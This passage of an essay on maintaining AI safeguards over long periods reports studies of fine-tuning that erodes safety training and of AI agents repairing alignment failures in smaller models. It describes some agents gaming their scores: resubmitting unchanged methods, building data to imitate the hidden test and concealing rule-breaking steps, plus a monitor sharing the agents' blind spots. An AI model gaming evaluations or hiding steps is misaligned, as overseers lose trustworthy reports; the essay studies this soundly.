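Later training can also remove safety training by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to roughly 30%. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the flawed code was presented as material for a security class. These models are now old,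 but the results are a good reason to repeat every safety test after an update, including tests that seem unrelated to the update.

The software around a model can deteriorate too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined successive versions of a coding agent with more than 300 automated tests. One update increased the amount of text the agent processed by 139% and another by 182%, and both passed every test. The tests checked whether the software ran, but not how well the agent did its job.

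### AI that repairs other AI

AI can also repair this kind of damage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

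The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents never saw, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which human researchers had also proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas.

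This was self-updating within strict limits. A separate program did the scoring, the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test, and a monitor had to approve each method's code. These limits were necessary because the researchers detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, while others built training data to imitate the test or concealed a step that broke the rules. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. If the agents had also controlled the scoring, as they would under full self-updating, they could have raised their scores without improving the model.

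Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems partly because good tests for them already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that other parts of the work have no such tests. Research done by AI on those parts could contain systematic errors that both people and AI miss, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe system. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone. Success on ten measurable problems doesn't answer that argument, but it suggests that writing a good test is often the hardest part of a repair.

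### What carries over to centuries

The most transferable finding is that AI maintainers need checks they don't control. It held for all ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's study. The reason is that an unnoticed mistake makes the next change more likely to fail, whoever makes it, and this doesn't depend on the details of current AI.

The error rates themselves transfer much less well. A thousand years of monthly updates is as long as 600 of Cuadron and Gupta's chains end to end, and the longest study of actual AI use, by He and colleagues, covers just over two years. The implied risk that a request causes a regression halved between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.3%. It would have to halve about 14 more times to reach one in 1.2 million, the highest rate of unrecoverable errors a safeguard can tolerate. Today's rate would also be low enough if no more than one regression in 15,000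 were unrecoverable. Most regressions are recoverable, but nobody has measured what fraction are not.

The claim that progress will continue that far is conjecture. Progress on the first premise could also undermine the second, because more accurate models tend to share more of their remaining errors. If the same few models come to maintain most of the world's safeguards, one shared error could produce a larger common-cause failure than any maintenance crew could.

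An AI maintainer would also need replacing many times over 1,000 years, and each replacement would update the part of the system that judges updates. Running the old and new maintainers side by side before each switch would show whether they agree, but not whether either would handle a new situation well. People need enough practice to take over if the maintainer fails. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people were reading less of the code within a year of the push to use AI.

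Most of this evidence comes from programs with many ready-made tests and an easy way to undo a change. A flood barrier has neither. An AI system could reasonably restore the barrier's control software from a stored original without asking anyone, but people should still have to approve any change to the water level at which the gates close.
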